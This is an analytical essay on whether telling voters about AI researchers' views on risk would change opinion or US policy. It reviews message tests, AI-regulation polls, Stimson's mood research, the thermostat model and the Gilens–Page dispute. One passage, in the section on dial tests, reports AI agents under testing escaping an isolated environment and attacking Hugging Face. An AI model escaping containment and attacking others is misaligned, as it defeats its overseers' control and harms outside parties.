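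Suppose a voter thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, and then reads that the median researcher puts the chance at 10 percent. If she trusts researchers, she should become less worried. Another voter, who assumed experts dismiss the idea, should become more worried after reading the same estimate. The average effect depends on how many voters of each kind there are. Predicting it requires knowing what people think AI researchers believe, but these polls measured only people's own views.

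A message about safety research avoids this problem because it contains no probability for people to compare with their own. But it may be less interesting, since people who already assume that researchers want more research on their own subject would learn nothing from it.

### Which messages people respond to

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages. This method, called MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything highly.

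Jobs scored best on average, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Plain statements of a risk did better than appeals to consensus on the two strongest themes. This is discouraging for messages built on expert agreement, but the result comes from only a handful of sentences.

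MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other, so one theme must come last even if all six work well. The researchers had no control group, and they asked people what would persuade them rather than measuring whether their views changed. The results suggest that a campaign with money for one advertisement should talk about jobs, but they don't show that a warning about extinction has no effect.

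Another experiment came closer to measuring that effect by comparing fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about AI catastrophe with a control condition among about 1,200 Americans. The fearful message raised people's perception of the risk the most, while the hopeful message increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, and a difference between two groups would have to be roughly d = 0.16 to be statistically significant. That is about three times the effect of the climate consensus message on Americans' support for action. A message written to stir emotion also differs from a sentence about what researchers think, and an immediate effect may not last until an election.

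In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested longer scripts on conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. The first script argued that listeners should worry about catastrophe because AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

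For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a story about an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Smartmania. Most second-round participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

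Engagious gives no sample size, and it also changed other parts of the script, for example by adding an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. The news was also different in the weeks when the two rounds took place. The comparison therefore suggests, but cannot prove, that an incident persuades conservatives better than a warning does. It is also weak evidence of how people respond to independent experts. Musk, Altman and Amodei sell the technology they warn about, so a listener might distrust them and still trust a survey of university researchers.

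Another finding from the first round matters more for legislation. Participants supported all six policies in the script, including government tests, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the gateway belief model, worry leads to support for action, but these participants seem to have come to support the policies in some other way. The experiment on hope and fear suggests something similar, because the message that raised perceived risk the most was not the one that raised support for regulation the most.

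None of these tests isolates the effect of telling people how many AI researchers agree. To match the climate experiments more directly, researchers could tell a random half of the participants what share of AI researchers want more safety research, then ask everyone about a specific bill. Adding a third group that reads about the Hugging Face incident instead would show whether expert agreement or an incident changes views of the bill more.

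### Polls after a year of warnings

In October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62 percent of voters feared for humankind's future, about the same as in August 2025. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from 2023 to 2025 in which around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

The simplest explanation is that the warnings changed few minds, perhaps because most voters didn't hear them or had heard similar things before. But the warnings could have had some effect even though the percentage stayed flat. People who were already afraid may have become more so without changing their answer. Others may have become less afraid because they use the technology every day. In the YouGov survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Polls are also too imprecise to detect an effect as small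 as that of the climate message. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points between two polls of 1,000 people each.

Differences in wording between polls can look like changes in opinion. In September 2026 The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) carried an Anadolu news agency report that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The apparent large increase from YouGov's 53 percent the year before may be due to wording, because someone can see a moderate risk of an event without considering it likely.

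Majorities on regulation are larger and cross party lines. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly interviewed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News in May 2026. Forty percent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said it was very urgent. Eighty percent, including 77 percent of Republicans, said regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. That last question is a weak test of support for a safety bill, because few people like to oppose the public interest and a legislator who opposes the bill will usually claim to be protecting it.

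In May and June 2026, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026) asked 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts about more specific proposals. Support for a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI ranged from 75 to 83 percent across these places. Between 71 and 85 percent wanted new AI programs to pass a government test before making critical decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Hodge's invented district, at 60 percent, would fall below both ranges.

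The program recruited people from opt-in online panels, and its district samples could be as small as 400, with margins of error of up to 7.6 points. Subtracting 7.6 points from the lowest figure for the agency still leaves two-thirds in support. The description of the agency lists useful tasks, such as anticipating problems and defining best practices, which may have raised support. Other polls are harder to interpret. NDTV quotes an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83 percent of Americans advocated "regulating or slowing" AI, but that phrase combines two policies that many people would want to distinguish.

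Support for international rules depends strongly on how the question is asked. In the Program for Public Consultation's national survey, 77 percent favored working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, including 78 percent of Republicans. When Fox News asked whether the US should coordinate with other countries or act independently, only 51 percent chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. Some people who say yes to a treaty evidently change their answer when the question includes an alternative, and a lobbyist or an opponent's advertisement would present one too.

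### The ceiling

When most people already favor a policy, a message has fewer people left to convert, which is called a ceiling effect. The table below uses the earlier bell-curve calculation to show how many percentage points of support several proposals would each gain among people who read a message. It assumes the message has the same effect as the American climate message had on support for action (d = 0.05) or the Czech doctors' charts had on vaccination (d = 0.12).

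| Proposal | Poll | Support now | Gain if d = 0.05 | Gain if d = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate with other countries on AI | Fox News | 51% | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Audit AI programs that already make critical decisions | Program for Public Consultation | 74% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Create a federal AI agency | Program for Public Consultation | 80% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Require labels on deepfakes | Program for Public Consultation | 86% | 1.1 | 2.5 |

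At 80 percent support, the ceiling makes the gain from a message about a third smaller than it would be at 50 percent. The reduction could be larger, because the calculation assumes that some opponents are close to changing their minds, and those who still oppose a popular proposal may be the most committed.

The ceiling also limits how much change a legislator could notice. None of the 28 districts has a majority against a federal AI agency, so no message could turn minority support into majority support in any of them. A member who votes against such an agency is in Hodge's position, and another point of support gives that member little reason to reconsider.

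There is more room to increase the issue's salience. In a June 2025 survey described by Trippenbach and colleagues, about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But news of expert agreement may not be the best way to make voters care more, since the messages that did best in the researchers' test were about jobs and children.

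### Incidents and jobs as rival causes

Even if concern about AI had risen during 2026, expert warnings would be only one possible reason. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, and people were still discussing it when Coxon resigned in September, so an October poll can't separate the effects of the two events. The share of voters who fear for humankind stayed flat in Reuters/Ipsos polling, so neither the attack nor the warnings visibly raised it. Engagious found that most of its participants hadn't heard of the attack, which may be why the effect the attack had in a focus group did not appear nationally.

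Search data suggest that personal stories get more attention than expert statements. Trippenbach and colleagues found a small peak in Google searches for "AI extinction" when the 2023 statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are a rough measure of concern and don't show which laws people want, but the timing fits a reaction to Raine's death better than a reaction to researchers.

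Even more people worry about jobs than about extinction. In the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. This concern goes beyond self-interest. Americans aged 65 and over, most of whom have finished their careers, responded especially strongly to messages about jobs and children. In the Fox News poll, they were also more likely than voters under 30 to call regulation urgent (84 percent compared with 69 percent).

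The supporters of safety tests in these polls include both people who worry about their children's job prospects and people who fear extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think this mix of concerns could help, because laws that people demand over jobs or chatbots, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, could also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that legislators might instead pass only a narrower law, such as an age limit for chatbots.

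## Public mood and federal policy since the 1950s

The experiments and polls described so far measure only what people tell researchers. To find out whether changes in opinion lead to changes in policy, political scientists have mostly compared decades of surveys with what the US government did next. They generally find that policy follows opinion, but the opinion is usually very broad, closer to "the government should do more" than to a view about AI.

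### Counting opinion changes

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro took the simplest approach in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). They collected survey questions that pollsters had asked Americans repeatedly between 1935 and 1979, and found 357 cases in which opinion had changed significantly. For each case they checked whether policy had changed too, up to a year after the last survey.

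Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43 percent of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22 percent, and did not move in most of the rest. So when policy changed, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if opinion made no difference. Policy matched opinion more often when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient.

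A consensus message might add 1 or 2 points to policy support, which is too small a shift to count as a change in this study. Pollsters also ask mostly about issues in the news, so the study includes few of the obscure bills on which legislators may feel freest to ignore the public.

### How to measure a public mood

The political scientist James Stimson combined the questions into a single index, called public mood, instead of counting them one by one. *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson 2017) explains how he builds the index and why the obvious methods fail. His data for 1952 to 2016 contain 154 questions. If pollsters had asked each one every year, there would be 10,010 results, but there are only 3,308. Pollsters asked about domestic communism from 1950 to 1952, for instance, and then stopped.

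The invented example below has the same problem. Each figure shows liberal answers as a percentage of all liberal and conservative answers.

| Question | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National health plan | 46 | not asked | 50 |
| Reducing income gaps | not asked | 57 | 60 |
| Regulating pollution | 63 | 70 | not asked |

Support rose on every question. The column averages (54.5, 63.5 and 55) rise and then fall only because the pollsters asked different questions each year, so they don't show that the public moved left and then back.

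Stimson's method avoids this by comparing each question only with itself:

1. Set year 3 at an arbitrary 100.
2. Only the question on income gaps covers both years 2 and 3. Its ratio is 57/60, or 0.95, so year 2 gets 95.
3. For year 1, the health question gives 46/50 of 100, or 92. The pollution question gives 63/70 of 95, or 85.5. Their average is about 89.

Mood therefore rose from 89 to 95 to 100. The software then repeats the calculation forwards from year 1 and averages the two versions, because the starting year has too much influence on the result. It also smooths out some of the sampling error and gives more weight to questions that move with the others. Finally, it converts the index back to percentages, so a mood of 60 means a typical question gets 60 percent liberal answers.

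The method recovers a known pattern from artificial data almost perfectly, which shows that the arithmetic works. It is less clear how well a single index can summarize opinion on so many different issues. Stimson reports that when the questions cover diverse policies, the percentage of variation explained by the shared movement is usually in the "high 30's", so more than 60 percent comes from the particular questions or from sampling error. The shared part is recognizably a left-right scale, and Stimson (2012), in *On the Meaning & Measurement of Mood*, finds that its economic and cultural sides are very highly correlated.

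### Four institutions and a one-year lag

To see whether the government follows mood, Stimson and colleagues needed a yearly measure of how liberal each institution's actions were. They measured the House and Senate by roll-call votes and by the ratings that interest groups give members for those votes. Their measure for the presidency included the briefs in which the solicitor general, the administration's lawyer at the Supreme Court, supports one side in a case between other parties. They measured the Court by the justices' votes.

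These measures capture activity more than policy. If the House votes for a liberal bill that dies in the Senate, the House looks more liberal even though the law hasn't changed.

In simplified form, the model is

policy this year = a + b × mood last year + c × party composition this year + e,

where a is a constant and e covers everything else. Using last year's mood ensures that opinion comes before policy. Party composition is the share of seats or offices that Democrats hold, and it also depends on mood, because a liberal public elects more Democrats. The coefficient b stands for anticipation. Replacement is c multiplied by the effect of mood on party composition.

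Suppose that b is 0.4, that each extra point of mood raises the Democrats' share of seats by 0.5 points, and that each point of seat share makes policy 0.6 points more liberal. Each point of mood then makes policy 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, points more liberal through replacement. If mood rises by 5 points, policy becomes 2 points more liberal the next year through anticipation, and another 1.5 points after the next election through replacement.

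Stimson and colleagues found that all four institutions responded to opinion. The House did so mainly through anticipation, the Senate mainly through replacement, and the presidency through both. The Supreme Court, whose justices never face the voters, responded more weakly. The difference between the chambers makes sense if House members, who face an election every two years, follow opinion closely enough to win most of those elections.

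The estimates of anticipation need some caution, because b captures any link between mood and policy that party composition doesn't explain. If a moderate Democrat retires and a more liberal one wins the seat, the Democrats' share stays the same, so any resulting change in policy can be counted as anticipation even though no sitting member changed a vote. The data also, despite covering decades, include only a few large swings in mood, which was liberal in the early 1960s, conservative by 1980 and liberal again around 1990.

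In *The Macro Polity* (2002), the same three researchers added a measure based on major laws, which answers part of the objection about mere activity. They also modeled the public and the government as reacting to each other, so that a run of liberal laws follows a liberal mood and then makes the public less keen on further ones. They found that mood responds to the economy too. A rise in unemployment can shift it without anyone learning anything new about a policy, so mood is a poor place to look for the influence of experts.

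### Eight decades in the states

The 50 states provide more cases to study than the federal government alone. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2017) measured how liberal each state's public and policies were from 1936 to 2014. A more liberal public predicted later liberal changes in policy, more strongly on social issues than on economic ones. MIT News reports that their data covered about 300 issues and that policy responded more strongly to opinion outside the South. Caughey and Warshaw found no sign that direct democracy or campaign finance rules affected how strongly policy responded.

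However, policy moved slowly, and large changes were the sum of small steps over many years. If a state each year closed 5 percent of the remaining gap between its policies and what its public wants, it would close about 10 percent of the original gap in two years and 40 percent in ten, and it would need nearly 14 years to get halfway. A change of opinion therefore has to last many years to have its full effect, far longer than any of the climate experiments ran.

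Because party control accounted for only a fraction of the response, Caughey and Warshaw infer that much of the response came from officials who stayed in office and adapted. This is encouraging for a campaign that hopes to change how a member like Dale Hodge votes without defeating him. But the inference is again indirect, and some of the apparent adaptation could be newcomers replacing members of their own party.

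### The thermostat

In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a device that stops asking for heat once the room is warm. In his model,

demand for more policy = preferred policy − current policy.

A voter who wants the government to spend $10 billion a year on AI safety research will ask for more if it spends $4 billion and for less if it spends $12 billion, even though her preference hasn't changed. When pollsters ask whether the government should do "more" or "less", their results can therefore show falling support for a policy because legislators have enacted it.

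*Beyond the Thermostat*, by Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, uses a small model to show how large the swings could be. Policy runs from 0 (most government) to 100 (least), with Democrats governing at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of voters are below 30, a third are between 30 and 70, and a third are above 70. Under a Democratic president, only the first third wants more government, so support in a poll is 33 percent. Under a Republican, the middle third wants more too, and support rises to 67 percent. In practice, policy changes gradually and some people think it is about right, so the swings are smaller and smoother.

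Wlezien and his coauthor Stuart Soroka think that people respond to what the government does, at least on important issues. Coggins and colleagues doubt that most voters know enough to do that. They think voters notice who is president and infer the government's policies from what they know about the parties. For example, voters saw the 2010 Affordable Care Act as a liberal law, although its central feature came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

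To test this, they divided Stimson's collection of surveys into 66 issues. For the longer series, they calculated the average yearly movement of opinion toward or away from the president's party. A negative average means that opinion moved away from the president's party, which fits the thermostat model. The last column of the table gives the probability that chance alone would produce an average at least as far from zero in the same direction.

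| Issue | Do the parties regularly disagree? | Average yearly movement toward the president's party, in points | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | Yes | −0.79 | 0.002 |
| Regulating business | Yes | −0.41 | 0.038 |
| The environment | Yes | −0.38 | 0.195 |
| Education | No | −0.15 | 0.171 |
| Spending on NASA | No | +0.89 | 0.066 |
| Science and technology | No | +1.52 | 0.050 |

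On issues where the parties regularly disagree, 20 of 21 averages were negative, and about half of those 20 were statistically significant. The average for business regulation adds up to about 3 points over an eight-year presidency. On ten issues without a regular party divide, only four averages were negative, and none of those was significant.

Opinion on equal rights for Black people, women and gay people followed a third pattern, becoming steadily more liberal whichever party held the White House. Coggins and colleagues call this absolute change because people's preferences themselves changed. They attribute it to social movements, major events and younger generations replacing older ones.

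### Would the thermostat apply to AI?

AI safety testing is both business regulation, where public opinion responds thermostatically to policy, and science and technology policy, where it doesn't. For now the public treats it more like science and technology policy, since the majorities for regulating AI cross party lines.

If the parties don't take opposing sides on AI rules, support for the rules should not fall merely because a president who favors them takes office. But the evidence on mood would also be less relevant, because the average of the nonpartisan issues correlates with overall mood at only 0.28, compared with 0.71 for the partisan issues. Squaring these correlations shows that the nonpartisan average shares about 8 percent of its variation with mood, and the partisan average about half.

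If the parties do take sides, support for AI rules should start to rise under Republican presidents and fall under Democratic ones. At the rate for business regulation, support would rise 0.8 points over two years under a Republican president. A consensus message has close to the same effect, so a researcher who saw support rise by that much after a year of expert warnings could easily credit the experts with a rise that party control had caused.

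However, the test uses the president's party as a stand-in for policy, so it is of little use on issues where both parties do much the same thing. Coggins and colleagues accept this, and say that on such issues the thermostat isn't false but "simply doesn't apply." Voters might still react to an AI law if they heard about it. Suppose Congress passed Hodge's bill with votes from both parties and wide publicity. If voters consider AI important, Wlezien and Soroka's version of the thermostat predicts that fewer would ask for anything further, because some of those who wanted safety tests would now have them. A modest first law could therefore weaken demand for a stronger one, when some advocates expect it to build that demand.

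Expert consensus would do the most good if it produced absolute change, which doesn't reverse when the White House changes hands. But Coggins and colleagues have in mind causes like wars, depressions and social movements. A survey of researchers is a much weaker stimulus than any of these, although a serious AI accident might be comparable.

### From a general mood to one technical bill

Legislators vote on details that few voters have thought about. Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1994), in *Opinion and Policy*, see this as the main problem in connecting opinion with policy. They answer that each obscure decision still partly reflects what the public wants in general. If Hodge senses that his district wants the government to do more, he may lean toward voting for dozens of technical bills, including the one on AI safety tests.

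This is a reasonable account of how inattentive voters can influence an AI bill, but it gives expert consensus very little influence. Stimson's data contain an average of about 51 results a year. If one of them concerned AI and had the same weight as the others, a 2-point rise in support for AI regulation would raise mood by 0.04 points. The true figure could be even lower, because the index gives less weight to questions that don't move with the rest. A recession that moved mood by several points would help Hodge's bill far more than the experts' survey would, even though the recession has nothing to do with AI.

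Policy can also follow opinions on specific issues. Federal criminal justice policy has followed how harshly the public wants to punish criminals, rather than general mood. During Ronald Reagan's military buildup in the early 1980s, constituents' opinions on defense added about $17 billion to appropriations. Roughly $16 billion of that came from a response shared by all members, including those in the safest seats, which suggests that members don't have to be in electoral danger to respond.

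But crime and defense were prominent issues, whereas people still ranked AI as a fairly minor one in 2025. In a book on opinion change, Stimson writes that public opinion seldom matters because the public "rarely cares enough to act on its concerns or preferences." It affects governments when something overcomes this inattention.

### Does the timing show that opinion causes policy?

Defenders of this research argue that it shows more than correlation because opinion changes before policy does, and there is little evidence that future policy changes predict today's opinions. They add that the thermostat is evidence against the idea that politicians lead the public. If a president had persuaded people to want a policy, support should rise as he delivers it, but on most partisan issues it falls.

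On taxes, health care and similar issues, this is a strong argument that politicians aren't simply creating the opinions they appear to follow. The argument is weaker on science and technology, where opinion moved toward the president's party by about 1.5 points a year. That figure may well be a fluke, since it is the largest of ten and only just reaches significance. Even so, science and technology is the issue most like AI, and it doesn't show the negative feedback that supports the defenders' case on other issues.

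Timing also can't rule out that experts persuaded legislators directly. Opinion can shift within weeks of a public warning, while a bill takes a year or more, so policy could lag opinion by a year whether legislators had listened to voters or only to the experts.

Researchers also cannot yet run the same tests on AI. Coggins and colleagues tested for a thermostatic response using data series that span more than 30 years, but the polls on losing control of AI that Trippenbach and colleagues cite go back only to 2023.

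## Whose preferences predict policy: 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002

Stimson's index of public mood can show that policy follows public opinion in general, but not whose opinions matter or what happens to a single proposal. To study both, Martin Gilens gathered poll questions about specific federal policies, estimated how poor, middle-income and affluent Americans had answered each one, and checked what the government did afterwards. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page added the positions of interest groups and concluded that average citizens have almost no independent influence on policy. If they are right, telling ordinary voters what experts think has little chance of changing how Congress votes. Other researchers have disputed their conclusion for more than a decade.

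### From poll questions to data

*Affluence and influence* (Gilens, 2012) describes earlier work by Alan Monroe, who compared what the public wanted at a given time with what the government later did. Monroe found only a modest match in the 1960s and 1970s and a weaker one in the 1980s and 1990s, though the match was closer on issues that people considered important.

Gilens and his assistants searched national polls from 1981 to 2002 for questions that asked whether people favored or opposed a specific change the federal government could make, without attaching conditions. They found 1,923. They removed those that lacked answers broken down by income, concerned a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court ruling, or had an unclear outcome, which left 1,779.

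Pollsters seldom ask about obscure subjects, so the data include few questions about tax breaks for a single industry, where lobbyists may find it easiest to win. The data also include many questions about ideas that Congress never seriously considered.

Very few people in an ordinary poll are at exactly the 90th percentile of income, and pollsters use different income brackets. So for each question, Gilens fitted a curve that predicts support from a person's income percentile and its square, and used its predictions at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. He treats the 50th percentile as the average citizen and calls people at the 90th "affluent." Their households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns notes that a family of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could be in this group.

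Gilens and Page count a proposal as adopted if the government made the change within four years of the poll. Of the 1,779 proposals, 588 (33 percent) were adopted. The other 67 percent include bills that lost a vote and ideas that never got one, which Gilens and Page cannot tell apart. Their results are about policy and are not direct evidence about roll-call votes.

To measure the positions of interest groups, they took the organizations that *Fortune* magazine had listed as the most powerful in Washington and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, for a total of 43. They recorded whether each one favored or opposed each proposal, and how strongly, and combined the answers in a formula:

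alignment = ln(strongly favor + ½ × somewhat favor + 1) − ln(strongly oppose + ½ × somewhat oppose + 1).

The logarithms make each extra group on a side count for less than the one before. If no group favors a proposal, the first strong opponent lowers the score by 0.69 and the ninth by only 0.11.

### Each predictor alone, and all three together

Bashir (2015), a critique of the study, reprints its main results. Each coefficient shows how strongly a group's preferences predict whether the government adopted a proposal.

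| Predictor | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page converted the coefficients into probabilities, holding the other two predictors at neutral values. A proposal has about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether most average citizens favor it or hardly any do. If support among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 percent, the chance rises from 18 to 45 percent. The chance is 16 percent when five interest groups strongly oppose the proposal and none favors it, and 47 percent when five strongly favor it and none opposes it.

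News outlets reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their findings. But they summarized those findings almost as starkly in a reply to critics on Election Law Blog, writing that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does."

### Why a strong predictor can fall to zero

The average citizen's coefficient falls from 0.64 to 0.03 because average and affluent citizens usually want the same things. In the invented example below, Congress considers 200 proposals and listens only to the affluent. It adopts half of the proposals they favor and a fifth of those they oppose.

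| Who favors the proposal | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 90 | 45 |
| Only the affluent | 10 | 5 |
| Only middle-income citizens | 10 | 2 |
| Neither group | 90 | 18 |

Middle-income citizens look influential if a researcher considers them alone. Congress adopts 47 of the 100 proposals they favor and 23 of the 100 they oppose, so their support seems to add 24 percentage points to the chance of adoption. A regression that includes both groups compares only proposals on which the affluent take the same side. Congress adopts half of the proposals the affluent favor and a fifth of those they oppose, whether or not middle-income citizens agree with them. The middle-income coefficient therefore drops from 0.24 to zero, while the affluent coefficient stays at 0.30.

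This answer is correct here, but it depends entirely on the 20 proposals on which the groups disagree. Suppose Congress had adopted three of the proposals that only the affluent favored, instead of five, and four of those that only middle-income citizens favored, instead of two. The coefficients would then be 0.10 for the affluent and 0.20 for the middle, so changing four outcomes out of 200 would make middle-income citizens look twice as influential as the affluent. Gilens and Page have more information than this because they use percentages, which can show that one group supports a proposal more than the other even when majorities of both agree.

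The two groups' positions correlate at 0.8 in the example but at 0.94 in the polls. An ordinary regression on such similar numbers gave Gilens and Page implausible results, which they attributed to errors that affect both groups. If a pollster words a question so that a policy sounds attractive, for instance, measured support rises among both rich and middle-income people. Gilens and Page compared 116 sets of similar questions from the same year and estimated that shared error accounted for 17 percent of the covariance between the groups' answers. Removing it lowered the correlation to 0.78.

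The coefficients of 0.03 and 0.76 include this correction. Enns finds that they are sensitive to the size of the correction, and he thinks the estimate of shared error is almost certainly too high. Nobody knows the true amount of shared error, so the study's small standard errors (0.08 for each income group) make the result look more certain than it is.

### Could the result be due to chance?

Bashir objected that the method of Gilens and Page can miss real influence by average citizens. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and the method still estimated it at essentially zero more than 20 percent of the time.

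Gilens replied in 2016 that two steps in the simulation had produced this result. Bashir had converted a continuous outcome to yes or no, which shrank the coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. He had also kept only the 5 percent of artificial data sets that looked most like the real one when each predictor was considered separately. In those data sets, the average citizen's coefficient averaged 0.11. When Gilens reran the simulation without these steps, it gave an estimate near zero less than 1 percent of the time. He added that high correlation between predictors makes estimates less precise but does not bias them.

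Gilens's argument is stronger than Bashir's. If the true coefficient for average citizens were 0.41, data like Gilens's would be rare, and Bashir made such cases look common by keeping only them. However, Gilens's reply is about chance and does not settle whether the correction for shared error is the right size.

Bashir's stronger point is that the model fits poorly. Its three predictors together explain only 7.4 percent of the variation in outcomes, and swapping the coefficients of average and affluent citizens barely reduces the number of policy changes it predicts correctly. Gilens and Page had acknowledged the low figure and suggested that better measures of the rich and of lobbies would raise it, though they allowed that other causes might also explain it. It is hard to say that the affluent dominate policy when more than nine-tenths of the variation is unexplained, although a predictor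 can matter without explaining much, as smoking does even though it explains little of who dies in a given year.

### The advantage of doing nothing

In these data, proposals for change usually fail, whichever group has more influence. The first three rows below come from Gilens and Page and the last three from Bashir.

| Proposals | Adopted within four years |
|---|---|
| A narrow majority of the public in favor | about 30% |
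| 80% of the public in favor | about 43% |
| Affluent citizens and interest groups both strongly in favor | about 56% |
| At least 80% of middle-income citizens in favor | 47% |
| At least 80% of affluent citizens in favor | 52% |
| Neither middle-income nor affluent citizens in favor | 23% |

Political scientists call this status quo bias. A bill has to pass two chambers and usually needs the president's signature. Its opponents can stop it at any of these stages or in committee. Interest groups add to the bias because they mostly oppose proposed changes. On the 1,357 proposals where at least one group took a position, most groups were opposed in 55 percent of cases and in favor in 36 percent.

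In the polls described earlier, about 80 percent of people supported a federal AI agency. Judging by these rates, a proposal that popular is more likely to fail than to pass within four years. The same bias against change works against the AI industry when it wants Congress to act, for example to pass a law that overrides state rules.

The adoption rates also suggest that a consensus message could have only a small effect on policy. The chance of adoption rises by about 13 percentage points between a narrow majority (perhaps 55 percent) and a large one (perhaps 85 percent), or a little over 0.4 points for each point of support. Even if public support caused that entire rise, a message that raised support by 2 points would raise the chance of adoption by less than 1 point.

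### Who wins when the groups disagree

Majorities of middle-income and affluent citizens disagreed on only 185 proposals, about one in ten. Bashir finds that middle-income citizens got the outcome they wanted in 47 percent of these cases, which contradicts Gilens and Page's claim that average citizens "generally lose" such disagreements. The affluent got their way 32 percent of the time when both middle-income citizens and interest groups opposed them, only slightly more often than the 30 percent for middle-income citizens when both the affluent and interest groups opposed them.

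An even record doesn't show equal influence, though, because middle-income citizens more often preferred the status quo in these disputes, and the status quo usually wins. For example, if they opposed the change in 60 percent of the disputes, and a third of all proposals passed regardless of who wanted them, they would win 53 percent of the time without influencing anyone. Their actual 47 percent is a little lower, which would fit a modest advantage for the affluent. But with only 185 cases, a difference of 6 points could easily be due to chance.

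Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same question in *When do the rich win?* and also found that the rich won more often than the middle, but not significantly. They found very little evidence that the rich win tax cuts and other conservative economic policies over everyone else's objections, which is what they suspected readers of Gilens and Page imagined. The poor did slightly worse than the other groups, mostly because the middle and the rich could block policies. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) also describes ordinary rich people's power as mainly the power to veto change.

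Gilens and Page can accept much of this. They claimed that when average citizens win, it is because the affluent or the lobbies happen to want the same thing, not that average citizens always lose. They also note that the disagreements include important subjects such as taxes, trade and the regulation of corporations. A later manuscript of *When do the rich win?* objects that their results show that policy responds to the rich, but leave open whether the rich get what they want.

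The same distinction divides Gilens and Enns. Enns's earlier article, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, looked at policies that middle-income and affluent people supported to different degrees. He found that policy ended up about where it would have if politicians had followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent, because the two groups tend to rank policies similarly. A policy with 75 percent support among the affluent and 62 percent among middle-income people may well be near the top of both groups' rankings.

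Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, on the website Political Science Now, that getting the policies one likes is different from influencing them. He said he had always said the groups often agreed, but he thought they agreed too seldom to leave the middle satisfied. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that he had not claimed the middle was consistently satisfied, and that he and Gilens disagreed about how much the groups agreed and what that implied.

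If middle-income voters get what they want only because affluent voters want it too, a campaign that persuades only middle-income voters won't change policy. But Congress would still respond to a campaign that persuaded both groups.

### Looking only at issues that divide rich and poor

Gilens had tried to separate the groups by keeping only proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the 723 proposals on which the 10th and 90th percentiles differed this much, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. According to Enns, this method can produce Simpson's paradox and so hide influence that exists. An invented example, with equal numbers of proposals in each row, shows how.

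| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

In both pairs of rows, adoption is 10 points more likely when support among the poor is 20 points higher. But if a researcher pools all four rows, the adoption rate is 30 percent whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor are in favor, so the poor seem to have no influence. The pooled rate still rises with support among the affluent, from 20 to 30 to 40 percent.

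The illusion arises because proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do pass more often for some other reason. When Enns adjusted for which group liked a proposal more, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He also simulated a government that responded equally to both groups and analyzed the results as Gilens had. He got −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to Gilens's results from the real data.

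Other researchers had used the same method to conclude that policy ignores women or even moves against their wishes. This is hard to believe, since women make up more than half of the electorate. When applied to political party, the method implies that federal policy ignored both Democrats and independents for two decades.

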